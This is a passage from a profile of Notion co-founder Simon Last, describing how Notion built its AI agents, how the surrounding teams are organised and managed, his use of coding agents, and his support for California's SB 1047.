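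He gave Every a fuller account of the method in 2024. He likes to begin a project as if nothing existed yet, then looks for small steps toward the result, so that Notion can release something useful along the way. The interviewer asked how he would rebuild Notion if he went back to Kyoto and started over with AI. Last said people would rarely touch the database. In a sales database, the AI would take the value of a deal from the salesperson's email and detect from a Slack conversation that the deal was in trouble. The salesperson would see a daily summary of progress, and the database would be in the background. The custom agents that Notion released 15 months later can do much of this.

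In the same interview, he said that designing interfaces for language models felt like his job description. He meant choosing the formats and commands through which a model works with Notion, such as Markdown instead of XML. He expected to do less of this over time, as models lost their quirks and eventually wrote whatever software they needed around themselves.

Only some of Notion's work depends on such predictions. Last says the company always has some people maintaining released features and others finishing features that nearly work, along with a few projects that are "a little bit crazy."

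The crazy projects can set the company back. Zhao told Sequoia Capital that his and Last's problem may have been "living too much into the future." He says their early attempts at agents went nowhere for a year and a half (more than two years by Last's dates), while morale sank and the company grew slowly. Zhao adds that revenue growth picked up around the time the agents began to work. That timing makes the bet look good in hindsight, but it does not show that starting so early helped.

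Sachs thinks the early start did help, within limits. She compares model progress to a river and says a team has to recognize quickly when it is swimming upstream, meaning that the problem is the model and engineering can't fix it. Her example is the attempt to fine-tune models for tool calling. She says the idea had some merit, but the trick was not to spend too long on it. She thinks a team should also see where the models are heading and have a product ready when they get there.

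### The Simon Vortex

Last needs other people to turn his prototypes into products. Sachs says Notion has a solid bench of senior engineers who move in and out of the "Simon Vortex," the company's nickname for the projects around him. Work there moves very fast and can change direction daily. She likens it to a skunkworks, a small group that works outside a company's usual procedures so it can experiment.

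Once a prototype looks worth keeping, engineers make it reliable enough for customers. They write evals for it, check that it meets the rules on health data and agree on terms with any outside supplier. The project gets a data scientist and someone to run the release only after this work is done. Sachs brings in the security team almost immediately, though, because a late review causes more delay and bad feeling. She says she learned lessons like this from bad experiences in her previous work at the brokerage Robinhood.

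An engineer in the vortex may report to one manager and work for another. Sachs tells prospective managers they cannot be territorial about this. She says Notion usually forms official teams after shipping something, and that none of the managers complained about lending the engineers who rebuilt the set-up chat for custom agents.

The arrangement lets Last start projects without having to run them for years, and it leaves plenty of work for everyone else. Notion's experimental chat has about a hundred checkboxes for turning unfinished features on and off. Sachs's response to the checkboxes was "Kills me," but Last thinks this works pretty well because nearly all the engineers have the taste to tell when a prototype doesn't belong in the product.

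Sachs gave the example of image generation, which came from an engineer on the databases team who wanted to make cover pictures for pages. Notion encouraged him to build it, but its software was built for models that return text, so the platform team had to change how Notion handled attachments and model responses. She also insists that whoever builds a feature keeps maintaining it, because otherwise a few people would end up maintaining everyone's prototypes.

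Last wants this kind of work to happen beyond his own projects. Notion holds company-wide hackathons, and at one in April 2026 it encouraged all employees to build a simple agent from scratch. He thinks hackathons are important for teaching people, but says a company that can build new things only at a hackathon is "kind of toast." He thinks a weekend prototype that turns out to be important should become the main thing the company is doing.

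Last also keeps up with colleagues through Notion's meeting notes, which have begun to tag anyone whose name comes up. He gets a notification whenever people discuss him or his work in a meeting he did not attend, and he then goes and talks to them about it.

### From a tiger team to about 90 people

The AI work began with what Last calls a "tiger team," a small group that could move fast. The team later grew to about 20 people, with subgroups for indexing, user experience and modeling, according to an undated AI Native Dev interview. The figure probably dates from late 2024 or soon after, since Last had apparently given no outside interviews before that November.

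By April 2026 Sachs was managing about 50 people who worked on core AI capabilities and infrastructure. Another 30 to 40 worked in partner teams that decide how the technology appears in particular products, such as custom agents and meeting notes. Together they made up 8 or 9 percent of the company, which Zhao said had 1,000 people. More employees than that work on agents, because the other product teams maintain their own tools for the agent. Last had told AI Native Dev that he wanted more teams to be able to work with AI, and that this was proving difficult.

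Sachs says she joined because the AI team needed a manager and Last needed to be able to go on vacation. She was also "the budget person" who found out how much model training he was doing. She makes sure everyone understands the objective and helps people decide what to work on first. She does not see it as her job to supply ideas or be the technical expert, and she thinks it would be a disservice if every idea needed approval from her, or from Last and Zhao. On Fridays, she and her colleagues go through some of the custom agent runs that used the most tokens, work out why they went badly and assign the fixes. She also manages the evals team.

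She does credit Last and Zhao with the culture that makes her job possible. Engineers at Notion have to be willing to delete code they wrote a few months earlier, and she says that willingness comes from the founders' open-mindedness.

Linus Lee's team did much of the patient work on the writing assistant's prompts in 2023.

Ryan Nystrom joined in December 2024, when Notion bought Campsite, a team communication start-up he had founded with Brian Lovin. Lenny's Newsletter's *Spec-driven development* describes Nystrom as a core builder of Notion AI and custom agents. He manages six or seven engineers and still writes code. In 2026 he was leading Project Afterburner, an effort to cut the time Notion's automated checks take on each code change by three-quarters. Coding agents make those checks more of a bottleneck because they produce changes much faster than people do.

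Every calls Last "the driving force behind Notion AI." That fits the first years well, when he and Zhao saw what GPT-4 could do and Last kept returning to the idea of an agent through several failed versions. It is less accurate for the agents customers use today, which Notion built after Nystrom arrived and while Sachs was managing the core team. It is even less accurate for the meeting notes product, which has its own team under a manager who had previously founded a start-up in the same field.

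Zhao shares the credit for the decision to pursue AI, but most of his job is other work. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he talks at length about hiring, sales, marketing and pay, and hardly mentions Last when discussing them. He once tried having his co-founders and other executives lead the company-wide meetings, but now leads every one himself. He says he and Last built the company in their own image, hiring designers who can code and engineers with a strong sense of the product. Zhao sees himself as a designer who can code, so Last is presumably the model for the engineers.

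### Managing coding agents

Last now writes much of his software through coding agents. According to daily.dev's summary of the No Priors interview, he describes his change from programmer to "agent manager." He designs a whole task for an agent and then verifies the result.

Last regards this as a deep technical design problem and does not think it resembles managing people. He told Latent Space that people are "fuzzy" and that nobody can treat a human team as a rigorous system. With agents, an engineer can specify exactly what happens to each code change, including what to do when one gets stuck.

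Last would like to build what he calls a software factory, in which agents would write, test, review and maintain a body of code with as little human help as possible. It needs a written specification that both people and agents can read, which can be as simple as a folder of Markdown files. It also needs very good tests, so that agents can check their own work, and a process for handling bugs. For example, one agent might find the cause of a bug and propose a fix, which another agent or a person would then review. In April 2026, Last said Notion was still trying out many designs.

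Nystrom's work already included parts of this. According to Lenny's Newsletter, an engineer can mention Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a comment on a Notion page and get back a proposed code change with screenshots in 20 minutes, using an internal system named Boxy. Nystrom also dictates ideas for Codex to turn into specifications, which he stores alongside the code for agents to implement.

When Last gave up training models, he no longer had to check on experiments before bed. Now he has a nightly check again, asking himself whether he has started enough agents. He wants to give them so much work that they will still be running when he wakes up.

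He once kept a single coding-agent thread going almost continuously for about 17 days. A thread that long does not fit in a model's context, so the harness regularly compacts it, replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter version. Last guesses this happened a hundred times. Eventually the thread hit a limit, which he says was a bug in the harness, and he wrote to the AI company that makes the agent to ask for more room. Sachs, who would not name the company, says its account representative then asked her whether Last was trying to prove string theory. Neither of them told the podcast what the agent was working on, so the story is better evidence of how Last works than of what he got out of it.

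### Interviews and the California AI bill

"I tend to keep a low profile," Last told Every in the interview it published on November 8, 2024. The host, Dan Shipper, said that as far as he could find, it was Last's first interview outside Notion's own productions. Last had already appeared with Zhao on Notion's First Block. Two more outside interviews came out after Notion launched custom agents in February 2026: one with No Priors on March 12 and the joint Latent Space interview with Sachs on April 15.

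In August 2024, the *Los Angeles Times* published opposing articles by Last and Lekas, a software industry lobbyist, on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Last supported the bill, and on August 16 he signed a letter in which Notion (2024) urged the governor and legislative leaders to pass it and said it would place no new burdens on the company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, called the veto a setback in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.
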